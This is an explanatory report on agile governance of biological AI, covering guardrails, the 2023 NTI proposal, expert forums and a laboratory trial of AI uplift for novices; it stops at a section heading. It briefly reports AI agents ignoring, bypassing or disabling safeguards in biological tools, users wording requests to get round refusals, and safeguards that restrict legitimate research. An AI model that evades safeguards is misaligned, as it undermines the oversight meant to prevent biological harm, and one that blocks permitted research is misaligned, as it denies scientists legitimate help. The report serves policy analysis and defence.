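# Agile National Governance and AI Model Guardrails for Biosecurity

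## What agile governance, biological AI and guardrails mean

Biosecurity is the work of preventing biological agents from harming people, animals or crops, whether released deliberately or accidentally. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help scientists design proteins, interpret genomes and plan experiments, and some of the same help could serve a person who wants to make a toxin or a pathogen (an organism that causes disease). The term "biological AI" covers any AI system that helps people understand or engineer living things. Guardrails, also called safeguards, are measures that developers put in or around such a system to make harmful use harder. Governments can require guardrails, encourage them or leave the matter to developers. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) wrote *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an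 American nonprofit that works against nuclear and biological threats. They asked developers to adopt guardrails at scale and governments to take a "more agile" approach to oversight. Writers on regulation had already borrowed the word "agile" from software development, where it describes teams that adjust to change instead of holding to a plan.

### Why rules fall behind

A regulator usually has to draft, consult on and defend a binding rule, and the product it covers may change in the meantime. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) calls this the "pacing problem", in which new ideas, products and business models appear faster than regulation can follow. It cites a Deloitte analysis which found that regulators had never edited 67% of the current sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations. This shows inertia but not necessarily harm,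 since an old rule may still be good.

Acting faster would not solve a second difficulty, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change in its early years, when nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controls, but by the time the effects are plain, controls are hard to impose. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, this is because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can detect and easily correct.

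The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem often appear together, but one can exist without the other. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know which law to pass. So a government that wants to be agile needs both a way to learn about the technology and a quick procedure for acting on what it learns.

Biological AI is a hard case of the dilemma. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall the copies, so control may stop being easy on the day of release. The harm that most worries governments is also rare and very large, so regulators cannot count on small accidents to learn from first.

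### Three accounts of agile governance

The World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018) gave the first influential definition of agile governance, as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" in which governments share the work with companies and civil society. This definition lists virtues and identifies who takes part, but an official could not use it to tell whether a given statute is agile.

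Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave a definition closer to a procedure. A study group it set up in 2019 published a report in July 2020 on rule-making, compliance, monitoring and enforcement in a digital society, and a second report a year later. The second report (METI, 2021) defines agile governance as a cycle that governments, businesses, individuals and communities run continuously and quickly. They analyse conditions and risks, set goals, design a system to reach them, operate it, evaluate the results and make improvements.

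The cycle has an inner loop, which changes the safeguards used to meet a goal, and an outer loop, which changes the goal itself. Suppose the goal is that no chatbot should give a beginner serious help towards a biological weapon. If testers get past a company's filter, the company redesigns the filter and keeps the goal. If AI systems start to operate laboratory equipment, a goal about chatbot answers no longer covers the risk and has to change. Most regulatory reform deals with the inner loop. METI's more demanding idea is that somebody should also keep checking whether the goal is still the right one.

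METI gave businesses a large share of this work because outsiders, including governments, find it increasingly hard to understand and monitor what companies do. In exchange, companies would have to explain their goals, risks and results to the people affected. A drawback is that the regulated company becomes the main source of evidence about itself.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, produced the most official statement of the idea. Ministers adopted its *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* on 6 October 2021. The Recommendation does not define "agile", but it defines regulation broadly enough to include rules that non-governmental bodies issue under power delegated by a government. It asks governments to assess rules in shorter and more flexible cycles, watch for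 coming technologies, focus on outcomes, allow supervised experiments and think about enforcement while they draft. The OECD's companion *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* describes this as a change from "regulate and forget" to "adapt and learn". It also notes that flexible rules give officials more discretion and involve trade-offs with predictability, legal protection and stability.

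These texts were written mainly to help new products reach the market. *Unpacking the OECD Recommendation on Agile Regulatory Governance* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2021) described the Recommendation as a guide to the regulatory structures that best support innovation. The OECD also considered public protection. It mentioned unlikely events with high impacts, and it advised governments to define safeguards for citizens and the environment when they exempt firms from a rule. But an agile system can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. Agility does not mean weak or hasty oversight either, and the World Economic Forum (2019) complained that people reduced agile governance to "fast and cheap". The accounts all describe oversight designed for quick revision as a technology changes, through monitoring, outside expertise, and planned review or expiry, and this shared feature is what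 matters for biosecurity.

### Legal tools

Several legal devices put agile governance into practice, but the World Economic Forum conceded in its 2020 toolkit that in many cases there was too little evidence of impact to recommend them definitively.

Under a goal-based rule, the regulator sets a result and leaves the means to the company. The Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority regulated drones this way, setting acceptable levels of risk and requiring makers and operators to show how they would meet them. The Forum warned that a company may lack the ability or the motive to work out what the goal demands, and that a regulator may be unable to tell whether the company has met it. Success is even harder to measure when the goal is to prevent rare catastrophes, because a year without an attack is very little evidence that precautions work. Regulators then have to measure a stand-in for the outcome,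 such as how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory test.

Technical standards can supply the detail that a goal leaves out. A legislature can write the duty into a statute and let an agency or a standards body revise the technical part, which is usually quicker than amending the statute. Japan's transport ministry used a version of this for self-driving cars. It granted exemptions so trials could start, worked out voluntary technical requirements with industry, adjusted them using trial data, and planned to finalize them once the technology was common enough.

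Voluntary standards and codes are even easier to change, but the OECD advised governments against making them the default. Its conditions for relying on them include enough overlap between business and government interests, access to the data officials need to judge the results, and credible sanctions for misconduct. The first condition is hard to meet in biosecurity, where a company may lose customers by adopting a guardrail that benefits everyone.

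A regulatory sandbox is a limited waiver that lets a firm test a product under reduced requirements, usually case by case and with protections for consumers. The OECD wanted sandboxes to have time limits, clear selection criteria and some defence against firms capturing the regulator that oversees them. A payment app that fails in a sandbox does little harm, but it is doubtful that the method suits dangerous biology. A regulator could still use a sandbox to try out a reporting procedure or an access check.

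Review clauses and expiry clauses both limit how long a rule can stay in force without being reconsidered. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule on a set date or after a specified event. An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends the rule unless the legislature extends it. Expiry forces a decision, but a useful protection would lapse if the legislature were deadlocked. A review avoids that risk but may produce a document that nobody acts on. A fixed review date gives companies some certainty, while an event trigger, such as a new capability in a tested model, could prompt a review sooner.

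### The kinds of biological AI

General-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini handle tasks in many fields, including biology, and the most capable are called frontier models. Companies train them on very large amounts of text and other data, and people with no training in biology can use them. Carter and colleagues expected the models of 2023 to be most useful for well-described laboratory methods and warned that they could state falsehoods convincingly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their most capable models through apps and other connections to servers they control, so they can inspect requests and cut off users. Other models have open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter.

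A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design molecules or genomes. Its users are typically specialists, and someone still has to make and test the designs it produces. Researchers in universities and companies build these tools. Many of these tools are small and open source, which makes access hard to control, while others have licences, lists of trusted users or deliberately filtered training data. Carter and colleagues thought design tools were more likely than general-purpose models to lead to agents more harmful than those found in nature, while general-purpose models were more likely to help a beginner learn about known agents.

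AI agents weaken that division of labour. An agent is a general-purpose model that has planning, memory and access to other software, and can carry out a long task with little supervision. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, cites tests in which agents could already take the first steps in choosing and operating biological tools. The Forum warns that combining agents with these tools may reduce the expertise a user needs and increase the maximum harm an expert could cause. Both dangers are forecasts, and the tests covered only parts of a workflow.

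Some agents may also direct physical work. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, autonomous laboratories (also called self-driving or cloud laboratories) can run experiments with little or no human participation (*Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, 2026). One company might supply the agent, a university the design tool and a third party the robots, so a rule addressed to only one of them would miss part of the process. The World Economic Forum used the term "responsibility problem" for the difficulty regulators have in deciding who should manage a risk that many actors share.

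### Where guardrails act

Guardrails differ in the point at which they act, and that point largely decides what can defeat them.

| Where it acts | What the developer does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out texts or sequences that could teach dangerous skills | Further training may restore part of the missing ability |
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse certain requests | Users find wordings that get round the refusal, and anyone with the weights may train it away |
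| Requests and answers | Runs classifiers, separate models that flag or block harmful content | Works only where the developer controls how the model runs |
| Access | Gives the model, or its less restricted form, only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked (managed access) | Outsiders may rebuild a restricted tool from published research |
| Monitoring after release | Looks for suspicious patterns of use, takes reports of hazards and closes accounts | Cannot reach copies on other people's computers |

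The effects of data filtering and refusal training remain in a model when someone copies it, although a skilled user may undo them. Classifiers, access checks and monitoring depend on the developer's control of the system. A developer who publishes a model's weights therefore also gives up most of the guardrails it could later improve.

The Frontier Model Forum pointed to experimental work suggesting that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside a biological tool. It concluded that developers need protections across the model, the agent software, the tool and the infrastructure. Monitoring also has to change, because misuse of a chatbot may be visible in one request and its answer, while signs of misuse can be scattered across an agent's tool calls, code and data access. Outside the model, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for and who the customers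 are, a practice called synthesis screening.

Guardrails are distinct from the work of checking and enforcing them. Carter and colleagues listed model evaluations among the guardrails, but an evaluation does not by itself stop anyone from misusing a model. It gives the developer or a government evidence about what the model can do and how well its protections hold. For example, a classifier that a company installs in its model is a guardrail. Outside experts check it by trying to get past it, which is known as red-teaming. If they succeed, a regulator with enforcement powers can fine the company or order it to withdraw the model. A company may have an excellent guardrail that no outsider has checked, and a government may test models well but have no power to act on the results.

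Five questions separate these matters in any system of public oversight:

1. Who decides? A legislature, an agency, a standards body or the company itself may settle what counts as an adequate guardrail.
2. What triggers a duty? It could be the computing power that went into training a model, a capability that testers have measured, the size of the company or its receipt of public money.
3. Who checks compliance? The developer, a private auditor and a government laboratory have different access to the model and different reasons to find fault with it.
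4. What happens on a breach? The answer may be a fine, a loss of funding, an order to withdraw a product, or nothing beyond embarrassment.
5. How fast can the rule change? The time that counts runs from new evidence about a risk to a changed obligation on the developer, including any period that the law allows for compliance.

Rules that are easy to update tend to be hard to enforce. A company can rewrite a voluntary code in an afternoon, but it can usually also ignore the code without legal penalty. A statute can carry heavy penalties, but amending it can take years unless it gives someone the power to update it.

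## The 2023 proposal for agile national governance

Carter and colleagues published the NTI report in October 2023, after structured interviews with more than 30 specialists in AI, biosecurity, biology and the governance of new technologies. They discussed preliminary findings with the interviewees and some other experts at an online workshop that August. They did not seek consensus, and they reported the group's views with phrases such as "a few experts" and "many experts" instead of counts. The recommendations, including agile governance, are the authors' alone, so the interviews support the report's account of the problem but do not show that the interviewees endorsed agile governance as the solution.

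The published list of participants includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the guardrails would cover, and an official of the White House science office. Almost everyone on the list worked for an American or British institution. This group was better placed to explain how safeguards work inside a model than how different governments could run a new kind of oversight, and the report accordingly covers safeguards in more detail.

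### What an agile government would do

Carter and colleagues wanted a "radically new" approach because they thought that traditional regulation could not keep up with changes in AI and that many ways of reducing the risk depended on developers in companies and universities. An agile government would therefore monitor AI and its biological risks, take in advice from the private sector, and adjust policy rapidly.

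Monitoring and advice are the easier parts, because a government can usually hire analysts and hold meetings under powers it already has. But what officials learn changes nothing for a developer until somebody with authority amends a rule, and most governments are slow to do that. Carter and colleagues offered three solutions in a single sentence.

One suggestion in the 2023 proposal is to streamline rule-making procedures "dramatically". A regulator could still make rules that bind companies, but in fewer steps. The proposal does not specify which steps to drop. The likely candidates are public notice, consultation, cost analysis and review by other departments, each of which catches some mistakes.

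Governments could also exchange information rapidly with AI experts outside government, or write policy jointly with them. In biology, information hazards make this harder. These are facts that would help an attacker, such as a list of the pathogens that specialists fear most. The interviewees disagreed about who should handle this information. A few wanted intelligence or security agencies to do it, some preferred a restricted circle of trusted developers and institutions, and one argued for a formal mechanism independent of governments. Export control law may also restrict what officials and scientists can share, and people who worked on DNA screening said they did not know whether it covered their software and databases. A government that wants to write policy with outside experts would have to settle these questions early, because otherwise no one may be allowed to tell the experts about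 the risks they are advising on.

The remaining suggestion is to empower non-governmental bodies that already develop guardrails. Such a body could revise a technical standard without waiting for a legislature. However, "empowering" could mean anything from a research grant to the authority to inspect and license companies, and the proposal does not specify which. Companies can ignore a body that has only a grant, while one that can keep companies out of the market needs rules on appointments, conflicts of interest and appeals, which will slow it down.

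Carter and colleagues expected some experiments to fail. They advised governments to try several approaches, evaluate them, and put expiry clauses on experimental governance bodies and processes. They did not propose such clauses for the guardrails. If a deadlocked legislature failed to renew an experimental body, the body would disappear, but a company's duty to protect its model could stay in force. Somebody else would then have to keep the technical standard up to date.

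### The guardrails for immediate adoption

The report recommended broad adoption of four existing guardrails: model evaluations, ways for users to report hazards, technical limits on harmful outputs, and access controls. Developers would implement them, and governments would encourage their use through funding, regulation and other incentives.

Nearly all the experts thought it important to evaluate a model before it becomes widely available, but they disagreed about how to run the tests and what would make a model "safe". Some of the most informative tests are illegal or dangerous. An evaluator who lets a chatbot try to obtain a controlled chemical would be breaking the law, and a test with a harmless substitute would not fully establish whether the chatbot could obtain the real one. Evaluators can also check whether a model suggests a new hazardous agent, but it might be irresponsible to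 make the agent to see whether it works. Even a good set of test questions is a hazard, because attackers could use it to learn how to get past a model's protections.

The experts had little confidence that testing before release would catch every form of misuse. This is the main argument for letting users report dangerous answers afterwards, perhaps with "bug bounties" (payments for finding flaws). Reporting is inexpensive and can work even when someone other than the developer runs the model. But it relies on honest users finding the problem, because someone who wanted the dangerous answer has no reason to report it.

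Technical limits include training a model to refuse certain topics or to follow a written set of principles. Developers have to know what to block, but biosecurity specialists hesitated to tell them. A few experts complained that this reluctance had hindered work on safeguards and made the size of the risk less certain. Biological design tools still lacked built-in limits in 2023. Many of the experts considered controlling access fundamental because built-in limits stop being effective once a model is openly released.

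OpenAI and Anthropic already had that control over GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, because users reached the models through an application programming interface (API) and never received a copy. Keeping such control is much harder for a university group that has a design tool but no staff to run a service.

### The controls left to research

This is partly why Carter and colleagues treated access to design tools as an open question. Academic culture favours open sharing, peer reviewers often need to examine the model, and other scientists expect to alter it for their own work. Restrictions could also harm researchers in poor countries most. Carter and colleagues wanted research on which tools to restrict, how to verify legitimate users, and how much useful work the restrictions would prevent. NTI has since proposed a framework for managed access, according to its *Reducing AIxBio Risks*.

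A small number of experts proposed controls on the computing power that developers need to train large models. Cloud companies could require customers to hold a licence or pass safety checks, and chip makers might build limits into the hardware. Many other experts doubted that such controls would work, because people had already adapted large models on personal laptops, many design tools needed only modest resources to train, and developers were trying to reduce those needs further. Later evidence gave these doubts some support. Teran reported in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that an open-source rival to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, appeared within six months, with comparable abilities and a quarter of the computing power needed for training. The objection is weaker for frontier models, which still require very large data centres.

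Data was the third area for research. A few experts wanted to restrict material such as pathogen genomes, companies' records of toxic molecules, and information about past weapons programmes. Much of this is already online in many copies. Pathogens also account for a disproportionate share of the DNA and protein records in public databases, so removing those records would damage tools with no connection to weapons. It was also unclear who should decide which data to withhold. Carter and colleagues thought it more feasible to manage access to databases that companies or hospitals already keep private.

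### What the proposal leaves out

In their recommendation on agile governance, Carter and colleagues did not name an agency, say what would trigger a duty, or set a deadline or penalty. Some of their interviewees suggested that oversight might begin when a language model had more than a certain number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) or was trained on more than a certain number of chips. They also mentioned licences for developers and safety terms in cloud computing contracts. Carter and colleagues reported these ideas but did not include them in the recommendation.

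This can fairly be defended on two grounds. The report addressed every national government, and no single agency could be right for all of them. A numerical threshold chosen in 2023 would also soon have become outdated. The second reason is weaker, because a threshold that needs frequent revision is a good reason to have an agile procedure, and that procedure has nothing to revise without a threshold or some other trigger.

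Other groups have said more while writing for many governments at once. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of a dialogue among experts from the United States, China, Russia, India and several European countries. The dialogue's working group on biology met through 2025. "AIxBio" is shorthand for the intersection of AI and biology. The document is from INHR, which has offices in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The table compares the two documents on the five questions for public oversight.

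| Question | Carter and colleagues | INHR/CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | National governments, possibly with outside experts or non-governmental bodies | National governments, with a designated institution as technical contact point and companies taking part in deliberations |
| What triggers a duty? | Not stated | Thresholds based on a model's capabilities, with no levels given |
| Who checks compliance? | Multidisciplinary teams evaluate models; no one has the task of checking developers | Governments run red-teaming or oversee it |
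| What happens on a breach? | Not stated | Governments consider "appropriate consequences" when tests find dangerous capabilities |
| How fast can the rule change? | "Rapidly" | Not stated |

Under the INHR/CNAS recommendations, governments would require regular evaluations of the most serious dangers, decide how to respond to a bad result, and consider mandates where competition keeps companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. The most useful addition is the link between evaluation and response, though the recommendations are still far from a statute.

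NTI later moved some way in this direction. Its 2025 post *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* called for countries that invest in AI to create national AI safety institutes with biosecurity as a core mission. The institutes would be independent of companies and would evaluate the safeguards that companies propose, but NTI did not say what an institute could do if a company's safeguard failed.

### Objections to agile governance

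One objection is that quick changes make the law uncertain, a drawback the OECD had already conceded. A company may spend a year building a safeguard to one standard, then find that the regulator has replaced that standard. A university group is worse off, because its grant may end before it can adapt a tool to the new rule. Uncertainty can also harm security, since a developer who expects the requirements to change soon has a reason to delay building safeguards.

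A statute that fixes the duty and leaves only the technical details open to revision would confine the uncertainty to a smaller part of the law, and notice periods would let developers prepare for each change. But these protections take time, so a government would probably also need a short-lived emergency power, subject to prompt review, to respond to sudden discoveries. Even with these measures, some conflict between speed and certainty would remain.

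Accountability is the harder problem. Consultation and published reasons slow rule-making, but they let the public see who asked for a rule and let courts examine it. Private-sector input can favour those already involved. A few experts warned Carter and colleagues that government requirements for many of the guardrails might serve the commercial interests of the larger language-model companies, while academics and smaller firms would find guardrails for specialised tools burdensome. Voters cannot remove the members of an industry-funded body that writes a bad standard.

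The expiry clauses in the 2023 proposal would make the outside body defend its record when it seeks renewal, but they do little about a bad decision in its first year. A government could keep the final decision on any binding standard, require experts to declare their interests, and give affected developers a right of appeal. The outside body would then supply knowledge and drafts, and an accountable official would sign the rule. This would be slower than full delegation, but probably still quicker than new legislation.

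Lu and Lewis, both at Harvard Medical School, raised a different objection in *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025). They argued that governments focus too much on "dual use", the fact that the same technology can help or harm. Governments therefore treat policy as a way to limit the worst risks while preserving as much of the benefit as possible, and, in the paper's view, neglect to pursue the benefits directly. Lu and Lewis wanted public money for work that markets underfund, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases, and national projects as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. They also wanted governments to watch for areas where useful applications could arrive sooner, and to involve the public in hard choices between risk and benefit.

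This criticism of NTI is only partly right. Carter and colleagues asked for guardrails that do not "unduly" limit beneficial uses, and one of their six recommendations was for much more investment in AI for vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance. But the benefits they describe are mostly defences against outbreaks. A government that followed the 2023 proposal exactly would have to monitor AI for biological risks, but would not have to notice when a safeguard held up a promising treatment. Interviews for Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, suggested that model safeguards do often restrict legitimate research.

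The two positions on testing are closer than the criticism implies. Lu and Lewis accepted that governments could require developers to test models against common benchmarks. But they wanted governments to define those benchmarks and provide central assessments, because leaving all of this to developers can burden innovation. This would be easier for a small university group than having to assemble its own team of microbiologists and security specialists.

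### The AIxBio Global Forum and the horizon scans

Carter and colleagues had also recommended an international forum on AI and biology, which NTI could start without waiting for governments. NTI held the first meeting online on 10 and 11 April 2024, with more than 25 participants, including people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants wanted to involve countries without advanced AI, and one said that the benefits would take investment while "the risks will come for free". NTI held a meeting in Cambridge, England, that June to gather advice on the forum's structure and on pilot projects to safeguard design tools.

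The result was the AIxBio Global Forum. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, its members include policymakers, AI developers, biologists and security specialists, and technical working groups prepare material for them. The Forum publishes analyses, statements and recommendations. It has no power over developers or governments, so it can provide the expert advice in the 2023 proposal but not the rapid policy changes.

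More than 35 experts signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* in 2025, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. They warned that, without sufficient guardrails, malicious actors might within a few years be able to use AI to design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. They called on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop governance and guardrails together. NTI organised an event about the statement for diplomats working on the treaty against biological weapons, which it announced in *A Call to Action* (2025). The range of signatories shows that concern extends well beyond NTI, but the statement is so general that a government could endorse it without changing its policies.

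NTI added its own requests in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It asked governments and private funders to pay for research on guardrails, and funders of biology to consider security when they award grants. It also asked governments to promote good practices, as experts develop them, through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. Letting experts develop the practices first avoids writing an untested guardrail into law, but a binding duty may then have to wait for experts to agree, which would bring back some of the delay that agile governance was supposed to remove.

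The Forum's horizon scans come closest to the monitoring that Carter and colleagues had wanted from governments. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, NTI publishes one every six months, using published research, the views of about 10 to 20 experts and a review by one of the working groups. Nikki Teran, a consultant, wrote both 2026 scans. For the first, published in March, she drew on the views of 21 experts consulted in late 2025. Teran wrote that the leading companies had prioritized biological safeguards, but that nothing required them to and no universal standard existed. In the European Union, however, the AI Act already placed duties on developers of the most capable models. Teran expected the next 18 months to show whether voluntary practice, evaluations and international coordination could keep pace with the technology.

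The spring edition of the twice-yearly scan covered events up to the beginning of April 2026. It was out of date within weeks, and Teran had to add a supplement on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 8 April, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. She could update the scan easily because it had no legal force. A government that tied duties to such a scan would need a way to act between editions.

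Several experts also told Teran that the field had produced many evaluation results without first deciding how much risk was tolerable or which capabilities should be off limits. They said officials could not turn the results into policy without those decisions. Faster monitoring would not solve this problem. In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an organisation based in China and Singapore, set up a working group on evaluation practice under the Forum. NTI said the group's members would come from bodies in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run these tests. The group is trying to make results comparable and to distinguish what a test measures from the conclusions it can support. A test may show what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds, or how much a person improves with the model's help. In its August overview of the project, NTI (2026) said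 that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk.

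## The laboratory trial of novices and what should trigger a guardrail

To decide when a guardrail is warranted, a government needs some idea of how much a model helps people do dangerous things. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as search engines, textbooks and video tutorials. Most tests of uplift take place on a computer, but in the summer of 2025 researchers tried to measure it in a working laboratory.

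*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this randomized trial. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial for eight weeks with 153 novices. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main methods, though half came from biological fields. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short.

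### How the trial worked

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could use search engines, scientific databases and YouTube. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which network filters blocked for the internet group. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

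The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much help they could give unfiltered. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, but Hong and colleagues reported that funders had no authority over the design.

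The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" therefore means only that the trial could not tell the groups apart, and does not show that the models gave no help.

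There were signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

### What the interval means

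Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines data with starting assumptions to give probabilities for the answer. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the assumptions are sound, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

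The range includes 1, which would mean that the models made no difference. Its lower end would mean that they cut the chance of success by about a quarter. The estimated probability of some benefit, meaning a ratio above 1, is 85.5%, and the probability of a ratio above 2.62 is about 2.5%. This is fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift for people like these using the models of that summer, but it doesn't show whether the models made no difference or doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues also chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

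Multiplying 1.42 by itself for every stage of a longer project would not match the trial's results, because the same model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together. The ratio also means little without the rate it multiplies. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, a ratio of 1.32 would raise the success rate to about 8.7%, and 2.35, the top of the interval for the core tasks, would raise it to about 15.5%.

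### Wrong advice and missing skill

One explanation for the small effect is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing the work. Another is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. A regulator needs to know which mattered more, because a better model would correct the advice but might do little to make up for a lack of practice.

Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the first explanation, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The evidence for the second comes from a later study by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, an American think tank. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA task, which begins with a planning step done entirely on a computer.

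The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Since only 12 went on to succeed, the physical work looked like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate at the physical stage was 41%, rather than the 21% the original count implied.

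The models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice cannot easily notice such errors. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so better advice would not have removed every obstacle. The 29 may also have been more able than the other participants, in which case their 41% success rate overestimates how often the others would have succeeded with a workable plan.

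### Success on screen and at the bench

Computer-based tests of the same generation of models gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets with expert scores, the assisted novices beat experts working without AI.

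In the study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one programming task each. The first group's small size limits how far the results generalize. The multiplier also compares two low scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, put accuracy at roughly 5% without models and 17% with them.

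The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of practical virology, according to the Hindustan Times, assisted novices scored 28%, experts 22%, and the latest models 55% to 61% without human help. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that people were not getting the models' best performance. That gap could close as users improve or as models need less skilful questioning.

A fourfold gain on screen could shrink to about 1.4-fold in a laboratory for several reasons. A test question states the problem, but a person at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it. A mistake that would lose one mark on a test may waste days in the laboratory. Laboratory work also has many stages, and an error at any of them can spoil the result. Someone with an 80% chance of success at each of five stages would complete all five only about a third of the time.

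The two multipliers also measure different things. The fourfold figure compares the accuracy of answers, and the trial's figure compares the completion of physical tasks. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, recommends asking what any AI evaluation measured and which claims that supports. By that test, the fourfold figure supports a claim about knowledge, and the trial supports one about beginners' work on separate laboratory tasks. Neither supports a claim that a novice could build a weapon. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and never asked anyone to obtain materials or complete a project from beginning to end.

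### What a regulator can infer about newer models

By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a newer randomized trial of novices in a laboratory, so anyone judging the models of 2026 has to extrapolate from those of mid-2025.

The transcripts give some reason to expect more uplift from newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the older models did. A newer model might help the people who gained least in 2025. But correct answers to old questions do not show that a novice would follow those answers successfully, and only another trial could test that.

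Tests of newer AI agents working alone suggest that they still have weaknesses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. A one-sentence hint often brought out the missing knowledge, which suggests that a user who knows what to hint at would get more from these agents than a beginner would. But these were professional research decisions, and the test had no human participants. In November, OpenAI introduced a larger test of 100 routine tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, but it also measures how agents interpret data, not how much they help a person.

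Some policy bodies have drawn stronger conclusions. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. That is a reason for concern, but those trials tested written plans, and the 2025 trial showed how much can go wrong in carrying out a plan.

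A regulator can reasonably conclude that the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest uplift, and that the uplift from current models is unknown but probably larger. The upper limit of 2.62 does not apply to newer models. The trial also left out trained biologists, who make fewer beginners' mistakes and could use a model for harder problems. A government worried mainly about them would need a different experiment.

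Repeating the trial is affordable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, put the cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one well-known written test of biology skills. It suggested that AI companies could pool money for such trials or that government institutes could run them. Time is a bigger problem, because the first trial took four people more than a year. METR thought later trials could be faster, but companies would probably still release new models before the results arrived.

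### Naming the trigger in advance

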